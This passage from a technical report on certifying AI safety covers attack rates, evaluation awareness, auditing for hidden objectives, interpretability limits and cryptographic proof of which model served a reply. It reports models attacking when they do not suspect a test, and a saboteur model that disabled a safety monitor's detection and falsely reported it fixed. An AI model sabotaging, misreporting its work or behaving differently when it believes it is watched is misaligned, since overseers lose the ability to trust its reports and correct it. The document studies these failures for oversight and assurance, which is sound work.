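| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
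| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but they also wrote much more often that the exercise might be a test of alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. In replays of the original incident, Järviniemi and colleagues observed that models that suspected a test generally didn't attack. They conclude that they can't confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the drop.

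### Why a falling failure rate is ambiguous

Suppose a model never attacks when it suspects a test, and attacks in a share a of the other runs. If it suspects a test in a share s of all runs, then

observed attack rate = (1 − s) · a.

For Mythos 5, with s at 2% and an observed attack rate of 60%, a is about 61%. A newer model with an observed rate of 1% might attack in 1% of runs and never suspect a test, or it might be exactly as willing to attack as Mythos 5 but suspect a test in just over 98% of runs. The test result would be the same, but in real use, where nothing suggests a test, a model of the second kind would attack about 60 times as often as one of the first.

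An assessor could calculate a from s, but the written reasoning shows only the suspicions that a model puts into words. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test unprompted in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have suggested the answer in some cases, so neither figure can be used as the value of s.

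The zeros in the table also need careful interpretation. GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for not attacking, so it might attack where the obstacles are smaller. For Opus 5.5, 300 independent runs without an attack would give an upper bound of 1% on the attack rate. But the runs were three attempts at each of 100 exercises, so they may not be independent, and the bound could be as high as 3%. It also applies only to exercises like these.

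Signs of testing can also raise the failure rate, because a model may behave worse when it thinks its targets are imaginary. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% failure rate may be higher than it would be with real targets. But models can be wrong about whether their targets are real, as Mythos 5 was. Anthropic later reported four other incidents in which testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model writes that nothing is real.

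### Measuring evaluation awareness

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models recognise tests. They collected 746 records of conversations and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to sort them. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the newest model in each commercial family did best.

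Models with these scores could behave quite differently in tests and in real conversations. Suppose a model with a score of 0.89 used the same ability during its work and misbehaved only when a conversation looked real enough. With the right threshold, its failure rate would be at least 53 percentage points higher in the real conversations than in the tests. For a score of 0.76, the difference would be at least 31 percentage points.

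Li and colleagues did not test whether models use the ability in this way. They asked models directly about a finished record, whereas a model at work may never consider whether it is being tested. They treat their scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, but this assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. Unprompted remarks give a lower limit, and Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also cite experiments in which researchers changed safety-relevant behaviour by altering the internal activity associated with test awareness. These experiments are direct evidence that behaviour depends on test awareness, as Santos-Grueiro assumes.

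*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of an advanced model because the model so often remarked on being tested that the results were not reliable.

### Tests built from real use

Testers can try to remove the signs that a model is being tested. In 2025 UK AISI used Petri, the standard tool, to build a test environment that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Models considered the possibility of a test substantially less often in this environment than in Petri itself.

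In 2025, Marcus Williams and colleagues proposed another method, which starts from real conversations. For the clinic, an assessor could take 3,000 recent conversations at random, delete the last reply from each and have the new model write a replacement. The patients' messages are genuine, so their wording can't reveal a test, and they occur in the same proportions as in ordinary use. This removes two of the main weaknesses of a rate claim based on invented messages.

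The model under test may still detect the test from the earlier replies in each conversation, because a different model wrote them. Li and colleagues found that records produced by Claude models looked more like real use to every model they asked, regardless of which company had made that model. Having the model under test rewrite up to nine of the final messages hardly changed the original model's influence. The clinic could avoid this by using only the first message of each conversation, but the certificate would then cover only first replies.

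Agents are harder to test this way. A tester can't let an agent send real emails or delete real records, so another program has to simulate the results of its actions, and the agent may notice that they are simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the July incident for this reason.

Replayed conversations also contain only situations that have already occurred. They are unlikely to include the blackmailer who words messages to extract names, and they can't include next year's database. A replay can support a rate claim about ordinary use if the assessor has good evidence that the model treats replayed and live messages alike, but it can't establish how the model would behave in new circumstances.

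The assessor could instead grade a random sample of the model's replies to patients once it is in use, which leaves no test for the model to recognise. A clean sample would support the rate claim for that period, but only after patients had been exposed to the model's behaviour.

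## Narrower alignment claims that evidence can support

An assessor who can't certify that a model is aligned may still be able to certify a narrower claim, for example that a competent search for hidden objectives found none. The value of that claim depends on how often such a search finds a hidden objective when there is one. Researchers estimate this with auditing games, in which one group trains an unwanted behaviour into a model and another group tries to identify it.

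### Searching for planted objectives

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a blind auditing game with a model that had learned to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and that they had trained to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Even if the teams were a random sample of auditors, this result is compatible with a success rate as low as 25%, at 95% confidence. It also concerns only one objective.

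People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so researchers have begun to use AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that one agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of 56 test models, most of whose behaviours are subtler than the clinic's leaks. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally. They planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

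The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. With 16 runs per model for each set of tools, the results included these:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied openings | 58.0% |
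| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Completing a reply that the auditor has begun, with varied openings | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

In the three most successful setups, a second model wrote the varied openings or prompts. When the agent had to write its own, it did no better than with ordinary chat, partly because it often didn't use the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to depend less on such help, so a stronger auditor might find more than these figures suggest.

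How the team trained the models mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment, but in 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment.

An assessor can use an audit's detection rate to work out how much a clean result should lower their estimate of the chance that a model has a hidden objective. Suppose they put that chance at 10% beforehand and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 58% of hidden objectives, a clean result lowers the chance to 4.5%. If it finds 22.2%, the chance falls only to 8%.

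These games don't measure false alarms, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour. An agent that must make ten guesses would also make ten about a model without one. Running the audit many times increases the chance that one guess is right, but also produces more wrong guesses for someone to rule out.

### A blind trial with innocent models

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's own audits on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three trained to sabotage work at Anthropic and two benign. When asked to repair a crashed safety monitor, one of the saboteurs made the monitor's detection functions return empty results and reported that the problem was fixed.

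An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher then had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly, which would happen one time in 32 with coin tosses. But at 95% confidence, three detections out of three show only that the detection rate is at least 37%, and no false alarms on the other two models is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 78%.

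The agent's overall reports and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always identified the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when the agent summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed other minor misbehaviour. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores. A certificate based on such an audit should therefore state how many of the conversations a person read.

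Treutlein and colleagues did not train the saboteurs to hide, and one saboteur wrote about its "hidden goal" in its reasoning. The researchers list subtler sabotage, concealment and evaluation awareness as the next things to test.

### Why a planted objective is a poor stand-in

A detection rate applies only to the population the test cases came from. Nobody can draw a random sample of models that developed a hidden objective by accident, because nobody has a list of them. The known cases have all been detected already, so counting only those would give a detection rate of 100%.

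Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and colleagues, which found that training on one narrow topic changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. An objective that formed gradually throughout training might leave no such trace. How hard the sample models were to audit also depended on how the team had made them, and nobody knows which method, if any, resembles how such behaviours arise by accident.

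In an auditing game, the auditors know there may be something to find, and the organisers know when they have found it. In a real audit, the agent might describe a model as slightly too agreeable, and nobody could look up whether this was the whole problem or a sign of a larger one. Sheshadri and colleagues saw a mild form of this difficulty. The Petri reports directly described one model growing steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent interpreted this as flattery and missed the planted behaviour.

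An assessor can truthfully certify that an audit of a stated kind found nothing, and can report an estimate of the audit's detection rate on planted behaviours. The assessor can only assume that the same rate applies to objectives that arise naturally.

### Evidence from activations

Behavioural tests can't distinguish two models that act alike in every test, but examining their internals might. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda rejects an argument he once accepted for why examiners must look inside. The argument is that a deceptive model can output whatever its examiners want to hear, while faking its internal processes seems much harder. Nanda objects that this holds behavioural tests to a standard of reliability that it doesn't apply to interpretability.

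The simplest internal tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise something in a model's activations, such as an intention to deceive. Its error rates have to be measured on labelled examples, so the problem with planted objectives applies to probes too. Even a low rate of false alarms can make a probe hard to use when the behaviour it detects is rare. Suppose the clinic's model leaks names in 100 of a million replies, and a probe catches 90% of leaks with false alarms on 1% of harmless replies. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms and 90 correct ones.

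In the games with 56 models, five tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models trained with the stronger concealment. Some individual gains were large. For a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 14 with a tool that answers questions about activations in English. However, it succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that only prompt the model.

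Changing a model's activations can also show whether good test results depend on evaluation awareness. Nanda and colleagues describe an audit in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's alignment tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with recognising tests from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. This is strong evidence that the 0% was misleading, but the rate in real use may not be 8%. It could be higher, because the change only partly removed the model's awareness, or lower, because altering activations can create behaviour the original model doesn't have. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models altered to be more honest often admitted to faults that nobody had planted and that they did not show.

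The need for such tools is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for an outside reader to check. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. For now, internal evidence can justify refusing a certificate, or support an estimate that also rests on other evidence.

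### Whether an explanation describes the model

Many explanations of a network's internals come from a second network. A sparse autoencoder, for example, rewrites a layer's activations as a short list of active features, each with a label such as "growing bacteria", then rebuilds the activations from that list. A transcoder does the same for a layer's computation. The labels describe the original network only if the second network matches it closely.

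Ladner and Althoff tested this match in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* by rephrasing sentences and checking whether the 20 most active features stayed the same. In one example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activated features for disease. After a slight rewording, the strongest features concerned workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on those features would have let the request through. Across five model families, replacing one word with a synonym left roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 features in place on average. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, roughly 5 to 14 remained.

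Tests like these find failures but can't show how bad the worst case is. Ladner and Althoff therefore used a verifier to bound how much GPT-2's layers differ from the networks that explain them, across a continuous region around each sentence that includes its paraphrases. For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1, the verifier typically proved that no number in the rebuilt activations is off by more than 1. Paraphrasing a sentence shifts the model's own activations by a similar amount. The match is worse in later layers, and attacks found large errors there too, so loose bounds don't fully explain the worse results.

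Training the sparse autoencoder at layer 6 to suit the verifier reduced the proven error by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed active under paraphrase. GPT-2 itself may be partly responsible, because an accurate explanation of an unstable model would also be unstable. Replacing a single word with a synonym changes GPT-2's predicted next word for 21% of sentences.

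The proofs cover one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff built each layer's region from sampled activations and did not prove that every paraphrase stays inside it. A proof about the whole model would need to show that everything leaving one layer's region falls inside the next layer's region, but the region at layer 6 is about five times too small. A certificate could therefore state that an explanation matches one layer within a stated region, but not that it explains the whole model. It also couldn't state that a dangerous feature is absent, because the second network may have no feature for it.

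An explanation can also be correct about a part that the model doesn't need. When Somani replaced attention heads in a small model with short programs and retrained it, the model regained its accuracy by bypassing the programs, and he had to change the training to prevent this. In his work on GPT-2-sized models, three connections were enough to explain how a model closes quotation marks, but an exact account of the very similar task of closing brackets needed all 144 attention heads. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a standard measure of importance on single inputs would lead someone to remove the wrong one of two heads.

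### Short proofs from understanding

Researchers who understand a network should be able to prove something about it with less work than running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on 151 tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The 64^4 (about 17 million) possible inputs are few enough to try them all, and on average the networks were right on 99.92% of them.

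The networks turned out to use a simple method. Each has one attention head, which gives about 3.4 times as much weight to a number as to the number one below it, and then copies what it attends to. The largest number therefore usually dominates the result. Using this structure, the team could check only simplified inputs with at most three different numbers and derive a limit for the rest. This took about four million times less computation than trying every input, but it proved an accuracy of only 95.3% on average. Shorter proofs relied on more of the explanation and gave weaker results:

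| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Simplified inputs | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| More of the explanation used | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Small parts of the network also approximated | 2^21 | 61.0% |

Unlike a proof of local robustness, each of these proofs bounds the failure rate over the whole distribution of inputs, with no risk of a misleading sample. But an assessor who accepts a 5% chance of error can establish the same bound as the second proof, a failure rate of at most 4.7%, if 63 random tests produce no failures.

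The proofs lose accuracy because an explanation always leaves something out. Gross and colleagues treat the unexplained remainder as noise and must assume that it combines in the worst possible way, so the proofs quickly become too inaccurate to be useful for deep networks. Suppose each layer adds an unexplained error of 0.1 and can triple earlier errors. The worst-case error is 0.1 after one layer, 0.4 after two, 1.3 after three and almost 3,000 after ten, even if the actual error stays small.

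People also had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one list of features for many layers. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the method gives an informative limit on the error within a single layer of a certain type, but the limit for the whole model is too loose to rule anything out. So far, compact proofs cover only networks that an assessor could test exhaustively, or fragments of larger networks.

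### Proving that the whole system is safe

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a different target called "guaranteed safe AI". In their approach, a world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out.

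The vancomycin controller is a small example. Its world model is the formula for the drug's concentration in the blood, its specification is that the concentration never exceeds the limit L, and its verifier is Marabou combined with Rocq. The proof covers every dose the network could output within the stated ranges, so it doesn't depend on any claim about the network's goals.

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that such a proof is about a description of the world, not the world itself, and that the threats people fear most are too complex to describe accurately. If a patient's kidneys fail during treatment, the drug leaves the body more slowly than the formula predicts, and the proof can't prevent an overdose. A world model for the clinic's language model would have to predict who reads a reply and what they could work out from it. A reply that mentions "the headmaster of the village school"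 identifies a patient only to someone who knows the village.

A world model doesn't have to be exact, however. Suppose the next dose must add no more than 10 units at its peak. If the real peak could be up to 25% higher than expected, the verifier can require an expected peak of at most 8, and the proof then covers every patient within that range. Doctors would still need measurements from patients to justify the 25%, so the claim that the proof applies to a particular patient remains an estimate.

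This works best where the system's actions are few and their effects are well understood, as with drug doses. Developers could also restrict a general model to such actions, for example by requiring a verified program to approve any dose it suggests. The certificate would then cover the dose but not other outputs or actions the model might attempt.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument divides this conclusion into claims that together would establish it, then divides those claims further until each rests on a proof, a measurement or an explicit assumption.

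Suppose the clinic's conclusion is that, over the next six months, fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies to patients' first messages will identify a patient. The assessor replays real first messages and has people grade the replies. To allow for graders who miss up to one leak in five, the observed rate has to be below 0.08%, which takes 3,744 tests without a failure. The conclusion then depends on four premises, about each of which the assessor has some doubt:

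- The sample was not misleadingly clean: 5%.
- The graders miss no more than one leak in five: 5%.
- Patients' messages will stay similar: 10%.
- The model treats replayed messages like live ones: 20%.

If the assessor is willing to treat all four figures as probabilities, the chance that at least one premise is false is at most 40%, the sum of the doubts, so the assessor can be at least 60% confident in the conclusion. Reducing the first doubt to 0.1% takes about 8,600 tests and raises this minimum only to about 65%. Halving the doubt about replayed messages raises it to 70%. An assessor who reports only "95% confidence" omits the other three doubts, which make up most of the uncertainty.

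A stronger type of evidence for one claim doesn't fix a weak premise in another. For instance, a proof that the filter removes every full name is not evidence that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. The claim about the filter holds even if the model behaves differently in tests, so the certificate should list it separately from the claim that depends on that premise.

For example, Treutlein and colleagues explain that Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* cites the company's audits as evidence that current Claude models are unlikely to sabotage the company's work. This argument assumes that an audit would detect a saboteur, but the blind trial tested that assumption only for saboteurs that don't hide. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a model is not an overt saboteur. Extending that claim to models that conceal their aims requires a further assumption.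 The researcher who did the auditing also worked for Anthropic, so an outside assessor would want to repeat the trial.

### A sample certificate

The example certificate below, for the clinic's system, uses invented test results. It doesn't use the word "aligned" because none of the evidence would support that claim.

1. *Proved:* No reply leaves the system with a full name exactly as the clinic's register spells it, because a filter replaces every such reply.
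2. *Estimated:* Graders found no reply that identified a patient in 3,744 replies to first messages drawn at random from November 2026, which puts the rate for such messages below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence.
3. *Assumed:* The graders miss at most one such reply in five, and patients' first messages until 30 June 2027 will resemble those of November 2026.
4. *Estimated:* Auditors found no sign of sabotage in the model, and they detect at least 37% of models trained to sabotage openly, with 95% confidence.
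5. *Assumed:* The model has no objective that would make it treat patients differently from test messages.
6. *Assumed:* The weights, instructions, filter and databases in use are the ones that the assessor examined, and this certificate lapses when any of them changes.

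## Tying the certificate to the deployed model

The last line of the sample certificate assumes that patients use the system the assessor examined. If the provider serves a different model, every other line can be true without applying to any reply patients receive. Providers can save money by changing what they serve. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways to do this that clients can't easily see, such as sending requests to a smaller model, quantizing the weights, skipping layers, dropping earlier parts of a conversation and reusing an answer to a similar question.

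Claims about a model's identity can be much more certain than claims about its behaviour. FAR.AI, a research organisation, writes in *AViD Workshop 2026* that proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods.

### Committing to one set of weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits long. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. Trial and error would take about 2^128 attempts. A developer who publishes the fingerprint of a model's weights therefore makes what cryptographers call a commitment, and can't later pass off other weights as the ones it named.

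For large models, developers often use a Merkle tree. A program hashes the weights in small pieces, then hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs, level by level, until one remains. To show that a piece belongs to the model, the developer reveals that piece and one neighbouring fingerprint per level, or about 30 fingerprints for a billion pieces.

An assessor with the weights can compute the final fingerprint and print it in the certificate. This identifies the certified weights, but it doesn't show which weights the server uses. The fingerprint also covers only what the developer hashed, and the same weights can behave differently under other instructions. Song therefore has the provider commit to the number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule as well.

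### Proving that the committed model gave a reply

A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker verify that a statement is true without seeing the secret data behind it. Here, the provider proves that it has weights with the published fingerprint and that running them on a given message produces a given reply.

The checker can verify the calculation without repeating all of it. Suppose a layer multiplies a table of inputs X by a table of weights W to get Y. The checker picks a list of random numbers v and compares X(Wv) with Yv. The two always agree if Y is correct, but if any entry of Y is wrong, the chance that they agree is about one in two billion, assuming each random number has two billion possible values and the arithmetic is modulo a prime of that size. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, the comparison takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. Modern proof systems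 apply related random checks to the whole network and use the commitment in place of W, so the checker doesn't need the weights.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to certify benchmark scores. The developer publishes the model's fingerprint, runs the benchmark and proves that the fingerprinted model produced each answer. With a further proof, the developer can certify the total score without revealing the individual answers. A user who later doubts a reply can challenge the provider to prove that it came from a model with the same fingerprint. At the time, proving a single token from a language model with only 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds.

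By late 2025 the models were larger, but proofs still took too long to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites 803 seconds for zkLLM to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a reply of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that even the smallest GPT-2 took 104 seconds for 16 tokens on ordinary processors.

Two systems from November 2026, FlashProve and Sable, are far faster. Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and introduced it in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports its costs. Solberg tested Sable on models with about 30 billion parameters in *Sable* (2026).

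| Source | Parameters | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | 2,781 s for one token | Yes |
| *DiFR*, on zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 s for one pass | Yes |
| Solberg, on Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | No |
| Pogorelec, on FlashProve | 400 billion, of which each token uses about 17 billion | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens | Yes |

With FlashProve, the provider takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

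A Sable proof costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. If the clinic used an open model of this size, proving all 3,744 test replies in the sample certificate would cost at most about $240 and take four days on one GPU, assuming no request is longer than 4,096 tokens. Sable doesn't suit secret models, because about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights.

The two systems also differ in what they prove. Solberg notes that FlashProve by default checks one token per proof, the most probable one after a given text. A patient's name usually takes several tokens, so the clinic would need FlashProve's optional policy, which checks every token of a reply but to a looser standard. A Sable proof covers every token, the random draws, and where the reply ends.

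Both systems rely on standard cryptographic assumptions and on correct software. For Sable, Solberg puts the chance that a false proof passes at 2^−103 under those assumptions. FlashProve's developers proved in the proof language Lean that their protocol is sound, but they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

The clinic wouldn't need a proof for every reply. If the provider used another model for 1% of replies, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one reply from that model. Proofs for the sample would cost about $19 with Sable. The provider must commit to the model beforehand and must not be able to predict which replies the assessor will pick.

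### Rounding and the served model

Exact proofs require whole-number arithmetic, but most servers use floating-point numbers, so their results depend on the order of additions. The amount of other traffic can change this order and so change a token, which can then alter the rest of the reply. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* observes that hosted models can give different answers to the same question even when the program always takes the most probable token.

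Sable and FlashProve avoid this problem by proving an integer version of the model. For the 32-billion-parameter model in the table, Sable's integer version chose the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. For two newer models, Sable's integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks. But a change that causes leaks in 1 reply in 500 would break the clinic's limit of 1 in 1,000 and might not affect a benchmark score at all. The assessor must therefore test the integer version, and the provider must serve it.

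Song instead leaves the server unchanged. The provider records intermediate values, commits to them and proves that each step in a random sample is correct to within a rounding tolerance. If at least half of the computation is wrong, a sampled step passes with probability at most one half, and 105 samples all pass with probability at most 2^−105. Even a provider that tries 2^64 commitments would succeed with probability of only about 2^−41.

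However, at this setting a provider could skip just under half the computation on every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% requires 691 samples instead of 105, and about 6.6 times as much proving. At a less strict security setting, one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds. Song has not yet completed the argument that this faster version hides the weights.

Weaker assumptions make proofs much faster to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to all of a model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a small selection, whereas zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove a pass through a 7-billion-parameter model. The faster method assumes that different models' internal values can be told apart, and it reveals some of the weights. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and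 colleagues, 2025) uses compact fingerprints of activations to detect changes to a model. Song notes that checking such fingerprints requires the weights and the full conversation, which an assessor with white-box access may have but the clinic doesn't.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer whose memory the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read or change. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one to run a test in which the developer keeps the weights secret and the assessor keeps the questions secret:

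1. The sealed environment starts a published program, and the hardware signs a fingerprint of that program. Both parties check it.
2. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form, and the assessor sends the test code and questions in the same way.
3. The program runs the test. The hardware signs the score together with the fingerprints of the weights, code and questions, and the signed result goes into a public log.
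4. Users later send messages to a sealed environment that loads the weights only if their fingerprint matches the log. Each reply carries a signature that links it to the test result.

Their prototype ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors, with its weights reduced to 4 bits. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for an unsealed, higher-precision version on a GPU. Most of this 48-fold difference is due to not using a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that suitable GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times. But large models need several GPUs, and at the time sealed environments couldn't extend across them.

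With this method, the reader of a certificate has to trust the hardware's maker. A provider could forge a result by using a stolen signing key or exploiting a flaw in the firmware. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that NVIDIA's white paper on the H100, a widely used AI chip, lists "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. This matters because the provider being assessed may have the machines in its own building. Repeating the test on several makers' hardware lets readers choose which maker to trust, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the weights or the test questions.

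### Training records

A fingerprint identifies the weights but doesn't show how the developer produced them. To learn that, an assessor needs a training record, which contains the settings, the random numbers, the data for each step and saved copies of the weights. The assessor loads one saved copy, repeats the next step with the declared data and compares the result with the next copy.

Rounding can make honest results differ slightly, so the comparison needs a tolerance. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) sets the tolerance by repeating honest training and measuring how much the resulting weights vary. The check recomputes only the last layers, which makes it about three times faster than a training step. In experiments on models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, poisoning 10% of a batch made the models refuse 16% to 56% of harmless requests that contained a trigger. The paper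 reports that the check reliably detects poisoning at this level.

A dishonest trainer can still make changes that fall within the tolerance. If the trainer knows which layers the assessor will recompute, it could also update those honestly and tamper with earlier ones. An assessor who checks only some steps may also miss the ones that were tampered with. Suppose a trainer tampers with 10 of 10,000 steps. An assessor who checks a random 5% of the steps has a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, and would need to check about 26% for a 95% chance.

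A matching step shows that the declared data accounts for the update, at least in the layers the assessor recomputed. The assessor still has to search that data for harmful examples and check where the random numbers came from, because some undetectable triggers enter through those numbers.

Zero-knowledge proofs can also cover training. For a 512-token sample, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving the operations it covers took from 15.7 seconds for a model with 0.125 billion parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the weights took about two minutes per billion parameters.

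### Detecting a substitute from its replies

If the provider offers no proof, an assessor can only compare the replies with what the certified model would write. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, evaluated comparisons based on text statistics, benchmark scores and token probabilities. They considered providers that quantize the model, replace it at random, or evade benchmark tests. A provider that recognises test questions could answer those with the certified model and everything else with a cheaper one.

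Substitution is harder to detect because honest providers may also change the output by adjusting the temperature, discouraging repetition or adding default instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for individual replies that remain improbable under the claimed model. Partial substitution adds such outliers, whereas providers' settings mostly shift all replies together. If 5% of requests go to a substitute, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of its replies. But a good substitute may write a reply that the certified model could plausibly have written, so a clean result can't prove that the provider is using the certified model.

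Fairness audits have the same weakness. A bank could use a model that treats two groups equally for an auditor's test applications and an unfair model for real customers. Schnabl and colleagues cite work by Grollier and colleagues (2024) showing that audits can enable this kind of "fairwashing", in which an unfair system appears fair. The bank can't do this if it has to prove that the audit score and each real decision came from a model with the same fingerprint.

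The proofs don't rule out a single network that treats test applications differently from real ones. The choice of score can also hide unfairness. South and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system with good overall accuracy that works much better for white and male faces. If the proof reveals only the overall figure, nobody can see the difference, so the assessor should require a score for each group from the start.

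### What ends a certificate and what carries over

Fine-tuning and quantization change the stored weights and therefore the fingerprint, so anyone who checks proofs against the old commitment will notice. New instructions or tools leave the weights' fingerprint unchanged, and the provider has to commit to them separately for the certificate to lapse automatically. *VeriLLM* (2025) warns that lower precision, pruning (removing weights) and altered prompts can all change outputs in subtle but important ways. Whatever the law requires for a modified system, the assessor has to work out which findings still have support:

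| Change | What can carry over | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Guarantees from an unchanged filter, and the recorded origin of the starting weights | Failure rates, audits and proofs about the old weights |
| Quantization | Guarantees from the filter, and output limits if a verifier bounds the difference between the two versions | Failure rates and audits |
| New system prompt | Guarantees from the filter, and proofs that already cover every prompt | Failure rates and audits |
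| Added tools | Guarantees from the filter, for outputs that still pass through it | Failure rates, audits and claims about the agent's actions |

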